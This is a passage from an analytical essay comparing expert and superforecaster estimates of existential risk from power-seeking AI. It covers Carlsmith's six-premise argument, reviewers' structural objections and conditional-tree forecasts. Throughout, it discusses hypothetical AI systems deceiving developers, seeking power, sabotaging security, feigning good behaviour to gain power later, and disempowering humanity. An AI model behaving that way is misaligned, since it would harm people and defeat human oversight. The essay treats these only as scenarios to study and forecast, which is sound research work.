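Aschenbrenner disagrees with Carlsmith more moderately, but their totals alone don't show where. His total is a tenth of Carlsmith's, although he gave the same numbers for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. The gap comes from the other three premises, and no one premise accounts for most of it: timelines (65% for Carlsmith against 25% for Aschenbrenner, a factor of 2.6), disempowerment (40% against 20%, a factor of 2) and catastrophe (95% against 50%, a factor of 1.9).

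On disempowerment, Aschenbrenner argues that a misaligned system would emerge in a world full of other powerful agents and AI systems that would keep it in check. He compares such a system to China and Amazon, which he considers powerful and misaligned but constrained by their competitors. Governments could also cut off the system's access to computing power by intercepting shipments of chips or destroying data centres. He therefore thinks a catastrophe would need either a sudden runaway gain in one system's abilities (known as "foom") or many AI systems coordinating to deceive people for years.

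Carlsmith replies that neither is necessary. No single human has taken over the world, and humans constantly compete with one another, but chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humans as a whole. He imagines several AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check while humans, unable to compete with any of them, lose control. Many systems could be misaligned at once, without conspiring, because nobody had learned how to align them.

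If something ruled out both runaway gains and coordinated deception by AI systems, Aschenbrenner should expect almost no risk of disempowerment, while much of Carlsmith's concern would remain. This difference suggests that they disagree about causal structure as well as numbers.

Carlsmith sees the dispute more as a matter of degree. He and Aschenbrenner both think people might defend themselves with narrower AI tools, strong cybersecurity and control of computing power. Carlsmith thinks these defences would be temporary at best as AI systems improve, and that their main disagreement is about how much protection the defences provide. A reference model could therefore include a node for these defences that both would accept, with an arrow to disempowerment whose strength they dispute. In the six-premise version, all of this appears only as two probabilities, 40% and 20%.

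The gap on the final premise, by contrast, comes partly from different judgements about what makes a future good. Aschenbrenner thinks that if humans failed to correct AI systems, those systems would probably be only subtly misaligned and might even have better values than ours. Christian Tarsney, who gives the premise 80%, finds it plausible that humans should have handed over power anyway in some of these scenarios. A reference model should therefore mark this step as a dispute about values.

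### Garfinkel and the meaning of disempowerment

Garfinkel's total, 0.4%, is almost the same as Aschenbrenner's 0.5%, but he doubts a different step. He gives alignment difficulty 15%, compared with Aschenbrenner's 40%, and doubts disempowerment and catastrophe less. He found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument. He also thought talk of giving an AI system "the right objectives" might misdescribe the problem.

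Garfinkel suggests that advanced AI may look more like an automated corporation, built from many specialised systems, than like a single mind. Misaligned behaviour could then come from how the parts interact, even if no individual part seeks power. Keeping people involved at key points might also work much better than with one unified system. Carlsmith agrees that the distinction could matter but is unsure how much. A diagram that included it would need a node for how modular AI systems are, with arrows to both power-seeking and the effectiveness of oversight.

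Garfinkel also struggled to assign a probability to disempowerment, because he was unsure which outcomes qualify. His example is Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human minds come to dominate the economy. Carlsmith acknowledges that it would be an edge case under his definition if advanced AI took over in a similar way, through a long series of voluntary trades that left most people without power. If Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner draw the boundary differently, their disempowerment estimates of 30% and 20% cover different sets of outcomes.

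Soares's numbers have a similar problem, because he uses his own broader concept of AI systems worth worrying about, which depends less on strategic awareness and requires a weaker kind of planning. He acknowledges that this might explain some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith, but he doesn't think it explains most of it, because he also expects AI abilities to jump suddenly and one system to gain an overwhelming advantage.

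### When the product and the total differ

Nine reviewers gave all six numbers, and eight of them stated a total close to the product. This is weak evidence that the premises capture their reasoning, because many of them may have multiplied the numbers to get the total. The exception is Kokotajlo, who puts the overall risk at 65% although his numbers multiply to about 44%.

His 65% estimate may include catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises. If so, 21 percentage points of it, or about a third, fall outside Carlsmith's argument. Soares similarly expects some catastrophes to begin when someone accidentally deploys a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy. Lifland gave separate estimates of 30% for the six premises together and 35–40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route.

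Another explanation is that Kokotajlo's numbers for the later premises are lower than his own views imply. People find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, so they may not raise their later estimates enough. Kokotajlo raised this concern, known as the multiple-stage fallacy, in his review. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland raises a related concern that the way the argument divides up the risk pushes estimates down. With timelines fixed at 77%, Kokotajlo's other five numbers would have to multiply to 84% to reach 65%, but they currently multiply to 57%.

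Kokotajlo also argued for giving some weight to other pessimists' opinions. A person can raise an estimate for this reason without believing in any additional causal route.

A researcher building a reference model would need to ask him which explanation is right. If there are extra routes to catastrophe, the diagram would need new nodes. If the conditional probabilities were too low, the researcher would need to ask the same questions more carefully. If he was deferring to other people, the diagram would stay the same.

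### The superforecasters

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to review the same argument. It classed ten of them as AI experts. The 21 reviewers first worked alone, in September 2022, and then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their own estimates. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's last forecast.

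| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated or median total | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

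By 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises, and their medians for those three multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. After the fourth premise the two are close, with the superforecasters at about 10% and Carlsmith at about 14%. Both therefore consider a trillion-dollar disaster from misaligned AI by 2070 a serious possibility. They disagree about whether such a disaster would grow into the permanent loss of human control, which the superforecasters give only a 5% chance.

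These figures suggest that the superforecasters' low total comes mainly from confidence that people would contain the damage, and much less from doubts about the technology. Skeptics and concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's research similarly disagreed about how resilient the world is. The figures also fit the hypothesis that both sides share much the same causal model, although some superforecasters may expect containment through mechanisms that Carlsmith's model lacks.

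The product of the medians is only a rough guide, because medians do not generally multiply to the median total. Suppose three people forecast two premises. One gives them 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the last gives 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the three totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. With other numbers, the product can be higher than the median total. Among the superforecasters working alone, the product was three times the median total, but by May 2023 it was a fifth of the median total.

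Some people also stated a total probability far from the product of their answers for each premise. One superforecaster, whom Good Judgment classed as an AI expert, gave the last three premises 7%, 5% and 6%, and put the total at 5%. Multiplying all of this person's premise answers gives about 0.007%. The forecaster may have meant the overall chances of high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe, rather than the chance of each if the earlier premises hold, which would roughly fit the stated total. The second anonymous reviewer may also have misread the last premise, according to Carlsmith's spreadsheet. Some apparent disagreements over the late premises may therefore come from people answering different questions.

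Good Judgment also asked its superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by then, losing control of it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200. This is higher than their 1% for Carlsmith's six premises partly because it assumes that AGI arrives, allows another 130 years for things to go wrong, and doesn't require all six premises to be true.

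The group's 40% for AGI is half the 80% it gave to APS systems by 2070. The definitions differ, so both figures can be right, but Carlsmith questioned whether the difference justified such a large gap. Researchers who drew a single node called "advanced AI" would not know which probability to assign it.

The results made Carlsmith somewhat more skeptical of his own estimate, but he did not move far towards the superforecasters. The arguments he had read did not persuade him, and he was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people see less risk than he does. He was particularly reluctant to defer on the final premise, which he regards as substantially a question of ethics.

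He also suggested that much of the skill in such forecasts lies in how people weigh considerations, rather than in which ones they include. If he is right, the superforecasters' numbers could reflect good judgement that their written reasons do not show. He and they would also share most of a causal model, though this would be hard to confirm from the reviews, since people find it harder to explain how they weigh considerations than to list them.

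## Reviewers who rejected the shape of the argument

Most of the twelve reviewers gave probabilities for Carlsmith's premises and also wrote objections that would change the causal diagram, for example by adding a node or a link. Carlsmith had already said that his argument was "not the only version" of the worry about AI.

### Factors the premises leave out

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wanted a separate step for warning shots, meaning accidents that alert people to the danger. At least half of the reviewers brought them up, but none of the six premises mentions them. They affect the answers only indirectly, because someone who expects useful warnings will give lower probabilities to high-impact failures and disempowerment.

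A separate node for warnings would help explain the gap between Soares and Carlsmith. Warnings help only if they occur and people respond well, and Soares doubts both in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so accidents that could serve as warnings would be rare. He also expects civilisation to waste any warning it gets. His example is COVID-19, which he calls a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. He did not expect it to stop even research that makes viruses more dangerous.

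Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but doubted that a system would be capable of that much harm and no more. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this point, so their disagreement is probably largely about how people would respond to less extreme accidents.

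Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems, and to advantages humans might have other than intelligence. He also suggested that humans might hand over power voluntarily. Carlsmith's argument concerns disempowerment that AI systems impose on people, so a voluntary handover would not count by itself. But Carlsmith explains in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that a handover could make a later seizure of power easier. An AI system that does most of a company's security work can more easily sabotage it, and one that runs the police can more easily coerce people. He arranges such scenarios on a spectrum, according to how much of their power the systems were given and how much they seized. A diagram could include a node for delegated power, with an arrow to disempowerment, to show that people could lower the risk by delegating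 less, even if alignment got no easier.

The anonymous computer scientist thought the argument neglected the connection between misaligned AI and human misuse of AI. For instance, if careless regulation makes both more likely, someone who estimated the two risks separately and added them would count some disasters twice. But the reviewer also suggested that misuse might provide warning shots. A criminal's AI-assisted attack could lead governments to pass strict rules before any system sought power on its own. A causal diagram would then need one arrow from misuse that raises the risk of catastrophe and another that lowers it.

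Aschenbrenner's full review contains a structural objection, although his objections look purely numerical in Carlsmith's summary. He wanted to separate subtly misaligned systems from catastrophically misaligned ones. He thought people would fight a system with terrible aims and would probably win. They might let a slightly flawed system take over, such as one that maximises economic output but neglects opera, and lose little. A causal model therefore needs two arrows from the severity of misalignment, because worse aims make a takeover less likely to succeed but more harmful if it does. Carlsmith's six premises average over both kinds of system, and Aschenbrenner wrote that he found the later steps less useful for this reason.

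Carlsmith did not accept those causal links. He thinks that in most cases where AI systems disempower humanity, people would have wanted to stop them and failed. He also doubts that a slightly wrong objective stays harmless when a very capable system pursues it, because measures such as economic output may stop tracking human welfare once a system optimises them hard enough.

### Whether capability brings control with it

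David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with knowing how to build one at all. He was skeptical that developers would teach goals through anything as crude as training data. The anonymous software engineer similarly suggested that further progress in capabilities might require better control over how AI systems make decisions. Aschenbrenner expected developers to solve the more basic alignment problems anyway, since a system that doesn't do roughly what its users want is of little use to them.

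All three would add a link between capability and alignment. Carlsmith's premises allow for it, because the alignment premise assumes that people can already build APS systems. A reviewer who thinks that capability brings control with it can give that premise a lower probability. But a reviewer who thinks alignment is easy for some unrelated reason could give the same number, so readers can't tell from the number which view a reviewer holds.

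These views imply different results if governments stopped all research on controlling AI systems but left other AI research alone. If control and capability are separate problems, developers would keep building powerful systems but understand the systems' aims less well. If Wallace is right, the ban would also delay the systems, because developers would lack knowledge they need to build them.

The form that Carlsmith's reviewers filled in gave a reason to doubt Wallace's link. In modern machine learning, people can often build a system that performs a task, such as predicting text, long before they understand how it does so. That fits a diagram in which capability can advance faster than control. It doesn't settle whether developers can still do this with systems that plan and understand how power works, where Wallace expects the link to matter.

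### Planning, objectives and the pull of power

In his review, Garfinkel uses "planning" for a different node than Carlsmith does. Carlsmith means choosing what to do in a particular case by predicting the effects of different actions. Garfinkel means improving a system's general way of behaving by practising in an internal simulation. He therefore doubted that a large class of simple neural networks could plan at all once training had ended, while Carlsmith thought they could. So their probabilities for planning systems by 2070 were partly estimates of different things.

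They also differ on how planning could lead to danger. Carlsmith focuses on planning because a system that models the world can work out that power would help it. Garfinkel thinks planning might matter because it hides what a system is learning. A villain who had to learn world domination by trial and error would alarm someone long before he succeeded, but one who rehearsed in his head might not. On Garfinkel's account, tools that let people inspect a system's simulations would remove much of the extra danger from planning.

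Garfinkel illustrates his doubts about "objectives" with a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands and sometimes plans a trip to the gym before deciding against it. He plans and understands how power works, so he meets two of the three conditions for an APS system, but he doesn't seem likely to seize control of anything. Garfinkel thinks that talk of objectives makes this relaxed behaviour sound like a delicate balance of powerful drives that one small error would upset. Carlsmith replied that the couch potato does have objectives, and would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He also thought the relevant comparison was with a superintelligent couch potato that outperforms people at science or military strategy.

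Their dispute about power-seeking is easier to place on a diagram. Garfinkel imagines an AI system whose trainers punish it for violence and for using the only fire exit in the building. In a new building, the system still avoids violence but uses a different fire exit. It hasn't learned exactly what its trainers wanted, yet it isn't seeking power. Garfinkel therefore rejected the claim that misaligned behaviour of some kind strongly suggests misaligned power-seeking.

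Garfinkel made a related point with a toy car. Turning on the engine gives the car far more places to go, so it would help with almost any goal about the car's movements. But if its trainers punish it whenever the engine starts, the car will quickly learn to leave the engine off. Adding thousands of possible speeds would make starting the engine more useful for most goals without making it any harder for the car to learn to leave it off. He concluded that the usefulness of power is weak evidence about whether a trained system will seek it, though he was less sure about systems that plan.

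Carlsmith called the fire-exit case useful and said that training systems to dislike power-seeking was one of his main sources of optimism. He worried that trainers would reward good behaviour without seeing the reasons behind it. A system might behave well because it expects to gain power later, and rewarding it could strengthen that motive. Still, he agreed that it might be better to ask directly how likely a system is to seek power against its designers' wishes. A diagram could then leave out the more general misalignment node, and the two of them would have fewer arrows to disagree about.

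Thorstad wanted more clarity about planning and about how much strategic awareness the argument requires. In later criticism he accepted that more power would help almost any agent, even a toddler or a toad, to achieve its goals, but this does not imply that the agent would try to disempower humanity. The argument needs a further step, in which the system judges that the benefits of seeking power outweigh the drawbacks and risks. Carlsmith has since acknowledged that his report paid too little attention to such trade-offs. Adding this step to the causal model means that strong security would discourage some systems from trying, as well as making attempts less likely to succeed.

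### Whether long chains give low answers

Soares, like Kokotajlo, suspected that Carlsmith's method suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look too unlikely. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain will stay fairly close to 50% on each step. Whatever the argument is about, this pushes the answer towards 1 in 2⁶ (about 1.6%) with six steps and 1 in 2³ (12.5%) with three.

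The problem is worst when one hidden factor affects every step. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. In an incompetent world each step has a 90% chance, and in a competent world each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%.

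A chain can reach the same answer if people condition each step's probability on the earlier steps having happened. Once the first step has happened, the world is probably incompetent, which raises the chance of the second to 82%. After two steps, the chance of the last is 89%, and 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 is again 36.5%. People who skip this adjustment will get an estimate that is too low.

Soares's example of the fallacy is an estimate by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. Carlsmith replied that if Trump might win mainly because he was a skilled campaigner, a good version of the argument would make that skill a premise. For AI, he suggested that the premise might be sudden progress or general incompetence. He saw less reason to think that the difficulty of alignment depends on when advanced AI arrives or how well society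 responds. Soares does connect timing with the chance of survival, so part of the dispute about multiplication is about which factors affect one another.

Carlsmith also argued that some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Breaking that prediction into parts is the right way to see how unlikely it is. He thought the case for AI catastrophe had at least two genuine stages, since AI must arrive and people must then die as a result, and that three was close to the minimum.

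Carlsmith's three-premise version is weak evidence that the number of steps has little effect on the answer. If the effect were large, halving the steps should have raised his total considerably, but he got about 5% both times. The evidence is weak because he presumably knew his earlier answer when he chose the new numbers. Soares guessed that more steps would lower his answer, and he tried going from three premises to six. He got 77% from the three, then about 69% from quick estimates for all six. The change was small but in the direction he expected, and he suspected that both figures were too low.

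*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that Good Judgment later asked superforecasters whether multiplying the probabilities of the premises gave a different answer from estimating the same event in one step, and in which direction. The group medians are a rough guide at best, but they show no consistent bias, because the product of the premise medians was at first above the median overall estimate and later below it.

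### Describing the same event as catastrophe or survival

Soares and Lifland both thought Carlsmith had put the burden on the wrong outcome. In his six-premise argument, catastrophe needs every step to go wrong, and one success anywhere would prevent it. They thought it was at least as natural to say that survival needs many things to go right. Both descriptions can be true of the same event, but they make people think about different factors.

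Suppose ten developers each build a dangerous AI system and rely on two safeguards, careful training and monitoring. Each safeguard has a 30% chance of failing, independently of everything else. A developer loses control only if both fail, so each has a 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, chance of losing control. The world stays safe only if all ten keep control, and the chance of that is 0.91¹⁰, or 39%. That leaves a 61% chance that at least one loses control.

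Someone who asks how a catastrophe would happen may picture one developer, think about training and monitoring, and answer 9%. A person who asks instead how the world would stay safe has to consider how many developers there are and what would stop the most careless one. They would agree on 61% if both thought of everything, but the first person may leave the number of developers out of the diagram.

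The 61% figure also assumes that developers' safeguards fail independently. If a safeguard that fails for one developer fails for all of them, the risk falls to 9%. Carlsmith expects failures to be strongly linked in this way. In his reply to Aschenbrenner, he traced widespread misalignment to a shared failure to solve alignment.

As an alternative, Lifland wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe from misaligned AI was extremely unlikely. He compared this to strategy board games, in which players often aim for a strong position from which they expect to win. In the final state he described, aligned systems would prevent anyone from creating dangerous ones. In an intermediate state, the main developers might agree to slow down while less dangerous AI tools watch for violations and help with alignment research. His diagram would need nodes for agreements,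 enforcement and the number of groups able to build APS systems.

Carlsmith thought that aiming for a good future in general was too broad, because it would bring in misuse of aligned AI, disappointing but not disastrous outcomes, and risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower it, and that his report could have stressed this more. Lifland conceded that risks unrelated to AI were outside the project, but maintained that even a forecast limited to obvious catastrophes has to consider which states would be stable.

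Soares gave an example of a chain for survival with three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three requirements, for instance if a less competent research community solved an easy problem. If the chance of surviving in such cases were 20%, the total would rise to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38%. Chains for survival can therefore bias an estimate too, by leaving out ways to survive.

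Carlsmith's appendix already contained versions of the argument in which readers estimate how likely each premise is to be false. Soares thought these didn't address his point, because any one false premise is still enough for survival. Someone who gave each of six premises a 50% chance of being false would put the chance of survival at 63 in 64. Carlsmith said he wrote these versions mainly to correct for a different bias, in which people think skepticism is virtuous and give a low probability to any claim in front of them.

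Some routes to catastrophe fall outside the six premises. Besides accidental deployment, Soares expected that a team might deploy a system it knew to be unsafe because a government had already copied the code and was using it more recklessly. Carlsmith could also imagine someone building APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or people mishandling an easy alignment problem. He doubted that such cases made up as much as half the risk.

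### How many objections were structural

The table sorts the twelve reviewers by their main structural objection, if they had one. It is based on Carlsmith's summaries, except for Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Lifland and Soares, whose own comments give more detail.

| Change to the diagram | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| Add a node or split one | Nanda, Levinstein, Aschenbrenner, Anonymous 2 |
| Link capability to control | Wallace, Anonymous 1 |
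| Redefine nodes, or doubt that misaligned systems seek power | Garfinkel, Thorstad |
| Replace the chain or use it differently | Soares, Lifland, Kokotajlo |
| None, only numbers | Tarsney |

Eleven of the twelve therefore objected to more than the numbers, although Kokotajlo's complaint may be only about how people estimate the steps. Many of these objections are compatible with Carlsmith's causal model. He could add warning shots or delegated power without removing any of its arrows, and he accepted several suggestions in his replies. Five reviewers disagree with the model more sharply. Wallace and the software engineer suspect capability may require control, Garfinkel and Thorstad doubt the link to power-seeking, and Aschenbrenner thinks worse aims make a takeover less likely to succeed.

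The review form could have raised or lowered this count. Reviewers used it to say whether each part of the report persuaded them, and they could also comment on the framing. People answering such questions about a long report usually find something to add, so a request for another node may not reflect a deep disagreement.

The form also made it easy to accept Carlsmith's structure. Six of its 20 questions asked for the probability of a premise he had written, after a summary of his reasoning. Another asked for the overall risk, but only from scenarios where all six premises are true. No question asked reviewers to list missing factors or divide up the problem themselves. On alignment difficulty, Aschenbrenner wrote "I'll accept Joe's 40% here" and then explained that he would split the premise in two, but in the spreadsheet he and Carlsmith appear to agree exactly.

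## Conditional forecasts: which events move each group's estimate

Carlsmith's reviewers mostly responded to steps he had written. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people to name the steps themselves, then asked both skeptics and concerned experts how much each one would change their estimate of the risk. It used what it calls conditional trees. A conditional tree starts from a person's current estimate of a distant outcome and branches at each event that could happen before then. Each branch ends in the estimate the person would hold if events went that way.

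### From interviews to ratings

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, by 2100. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise this estimate a lot. They chose the best one and gave a new estimate, assuming it had happened. They repeated these steps for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070.

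Fifteen of the 21 experts named events related to alignment, and ten named concrete harms. One named the arrival of advanced, planning, strategically aware AI, as Carlsmith defines it. This overlap suggests that the experts share some nodes in their causal models, but the team found them through its funders and its own contacts, so they weren't a cross-section of the field. Thirteen put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

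The researchers turned the interviewees' answers into 75 forecasting questions, and this sometimes changed the event an interviewee had described. One interviewee imagined AI systems locking many people out of control over some important part of their lives, and society responding inadequately. The final question covers the lockout but not the response, so a forecaster could imagine society reacting well or badly.

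Eight superforecasters then rated 13 questions that had passed a quick screening, and later rated a few more. Eleven concerned experts each rated three or six of the 13, chosen at random. On average, the superforecasters put the extinction risk at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. The superforecasters already knew the concerned side's arguments, because they had taken part in a long debate that the institute organised between skeptics and concerned experts.

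### How far each event moves the estimates

For each event, the raters gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. The relative risk is the second probability divided by the rater's original estimate of extinction. A relative risk of 2 means the event would double the rater's estimate, and one below 1 means the event would lower it. If the two groups share a causal model, an event that raises one group's estimate should usually raise the other's too.

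The table gives each group's average answers for ten of the events.

| Event | Chance, superforecasters | Relative risk, superforecasters | Chance, experts | Relative risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, movement, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 13.4 | 37% | 1.9 |
| By 2030, a leading lab's AI system behaves deceptively | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
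| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 17% | 1.2 |
| By 2030, specialists judge cheap, extinction-level pathogens feasible | 39% | 1.9 | 25% | 0.8 |
| By 2030, AI systems make large-scale purchases on their own | 35% | 1.0 | 54% | 1.6 |
| By 2040, an AI system matches graduate students in a two-hour exam | 53% | 1.0 | 60% | 1.4 |
| By 2050, developers try to shut down an AI system that has sought power | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
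| By 2050, AI causes over a million unintended deaths and the response achieves little | 6% | 23.2 | not asked | not asked |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 46% | 1.5 |

Both groups rated the same 13 events. Six raised both groups' averages, and four left the superforecasters' average roughly unchanged. The remaining three moved the averages in opposite directions: feasible pathogens, no aligned AGI, and an AI system passing a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030 (1.1 for superforecasters and 0.8 for experts).

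Both groups also ranked the same 2030 event first for value of information, which is how much someone expects the answer to a question to change their estimate. In this event, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or movement. The shared ranking is weak evidence that the groups agree about a link between the event and extinction, because one person accounts for almost all of the superforecasters' average. On average, they thought the event would multiply the risk of extinction by 13.4. That one forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and thought it would raise the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven had an average multiplier of about 1, which means no change. Three of them would not have changed their estimate, and one would have lowered it.

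Even that one forecaster may not have held the view firmly. In the screening round two months earlier, which allowed about a minute per question, the same person's answers implied that the event was far less informative. Across all the 2030 questions, the value of information calculated from the superforecasters' quick answers barely correlated (0.03) with the value calculated from their slower ones. The five experts who rated the event agreed more with one another, although one of them also raised their average.

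Relative risks are hard to compare between people who disagree about how likely an event is, even if they agree about its effect. Suppose two people both think extinction would be four times as likely with an event as without it. One gives the event a 10% chance, so her relative risk is 4 ÷ (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1), or 3.1. The other gives it a 60% chance, so his current estimate already includes much of the danger, and his relative risk is 4 ÷ (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1), or 1.4. The experts thought a deceptive AI system was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, which could partly explain why the experts' relative risk was 1.1 and the superforecasters' was 3.2. Probabilities also cannot exceed 100%, so no event could multiply an estimate of 16.8% by more than six.

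The direction of a change is therefore better evidence about causal structure than its size, but with so few raters, even the direction is uncertain. Seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts answered each question, and different experts saw different questions. For every event, at least one rater would barely have changed their estimate. An average of 0.8 or 1.5 could easily have fallen on the other side of 1 if the researchers had recruited a few different people.

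The experts found events dated 2040 to 2070 more informative than those dated 2030. This pattern was more robust, holding when the researchers removed any single question or respondent. The superforecasters showed no clear difference between earlier and later events. The experts' estimates may therefore depend more on the later parts of their causal model, which near-term news would do little to test.

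None of these events would come close to closing the gap between the groups. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four events: the cut-offs by 2030, feasible pathogens, a million deaths and a power-seeking system. By then two of the seven had raised their estimates about fourfold, and the average across the seven was 0.94%. If all four events happened, that average would rise by a factor of 10.7 to about 10%, still below the experts' average before any of the events had happened. If no power-seeking incident occurred by 2050, the experts would multiply their estimate by 0.6, which would also leave them at about 10%. Much of the gap must therefore come from something other than whether these events happen, such as how well people could recover from them.

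### When "no aligned AGI" means no AGI

Experts and superforecasters may move their estimates in opposite directions on "no aligned AGI" because they picture it happening for different reasons. The event happens if, by 2070, no AI system meets all four of these conditions: it scores highly on hard questions in many subjects, scores highly on programming problems, does well on alignment tests, and convinces safety researchers that it is truly aligned. The event could therefore happen because systems lack ability, because they are misaligned, or because researchers are unsure whether they are aligned.

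McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the event as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind. Evidence from the 2022 tournament supports this reading. According to an analysis Hadshar wrote with the institute, superforecasters there more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Learning that it had not arrived should therefore lower their estimate.

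Two people can even revise their estimates in opposite directions after the same event while agreeing on every causal link. For example, a skeptic and a concerned expert might both put the risk of extinction at zero without AGI, 1% with aligned AGI and 10% with misaligned AGI, and disagree only about how likely each scenario is.

| | No AGI | Misaligned AGI | Aligned AGI | Risk now | Risk if no aligned AGI | Relative risk |
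|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 38% | 2% | 60% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| Concerned expert | 10% | 30% | 60% | 3.6% | 7.5% | 2.1 |

The skeptic and the concerned expert both give a 40% chance that there will be no aligned AGI. Most of the skeptic's 40% consists of worlds with no AGI at all, so learning that there will be no aligned AGI is reassuring to the skeptic, while most of the concerned expert's 40% consists of worlds with misaligned AGI. A researcher who saw only the relative risks might conclude that the two disagree about causal structure, when they disagree only about parameters.

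Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by asking separately whether AGI will arrive and whether it will be aligned if it does. The original question may also be less ambiguous now, because AI systems have improved so much since 2023 that forecasters might take the first two conditions for granted and think mainly about alignment.

The difference over pathogens is harder to explain. The event counts as having happened if at least 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists agree that someone could create an extinction-level pathogen within 70 years, and at least 30% think it could cost less than $5 million. The study counted extinction as caused by AI if it would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the preceding year, so a forecaster who expects AI to help people make such pathogens would raise their estimate. One who sees pathogens as a separate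 danger might lower it, because a pandemic could destroy or set back civilisation before advanced AI arrived. This would be a structural disagreement, but the report doesn't give the experts' reasons, and only five answered the question, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Signs and causes

An event can change someone's estimate without causing the outcome, as the barometer example showed. If a lab discovered that its AI system had deceived its developers, for example, that would be a bad sign about how such systems behave, but the discovery might make the world safer because the developers could then work on the problem. The interviewers did not restrict the trees to causal links or ask which links were causal.

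Will Aldred, commenting on an online summary of *Conditional Trees*, was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems cut many people off from money or voting than if they did not. Such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it could also lead companies and governments to take the danger more seriously. He thought it far from obvious which effect would be larger.

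A helpful warning can still have a relative risk above 1. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, a warning event has a 60% chance of happening, and the risk of extinction is 30% without the warning and 20% with it, because people respond to it. If AI is easy to control, the warning has a 10% chance of happening and the risk is zero either way.

The overall risk is 0.5 × (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30%), or 12%. The chance of a warning is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%. After a warning, the chance that AI is hard to control rises from 50% to 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or 86%, and the risk of extinction rises to 0.86 × 20%, or about 17%. The relative risk is therefore 17% ÷ 12%, or about 1.4, even though the warning never makes anyone less safe. An expert who gave this answer might put a minus sign on the arrow from warnings to risk, but a researcher who looked only at the relative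 risk would put a plus sign there.

Avital Morris, a co-author of the study, replied to Aldred that very few experts had answered the question. She added that these experts might not expect this kind of event to prompt a useful reaction, or might think it especially hard to recover from. In the institute's debate between skeptics and concerned experts, the researchers had asked about "escalating warning shots", in which AI kills many people or causes great damage. The concerned participants, many of whom also took part in *Conditional Trees*, would have lowered their risk estimates after such events, mostly for the reasons Aldred gave.

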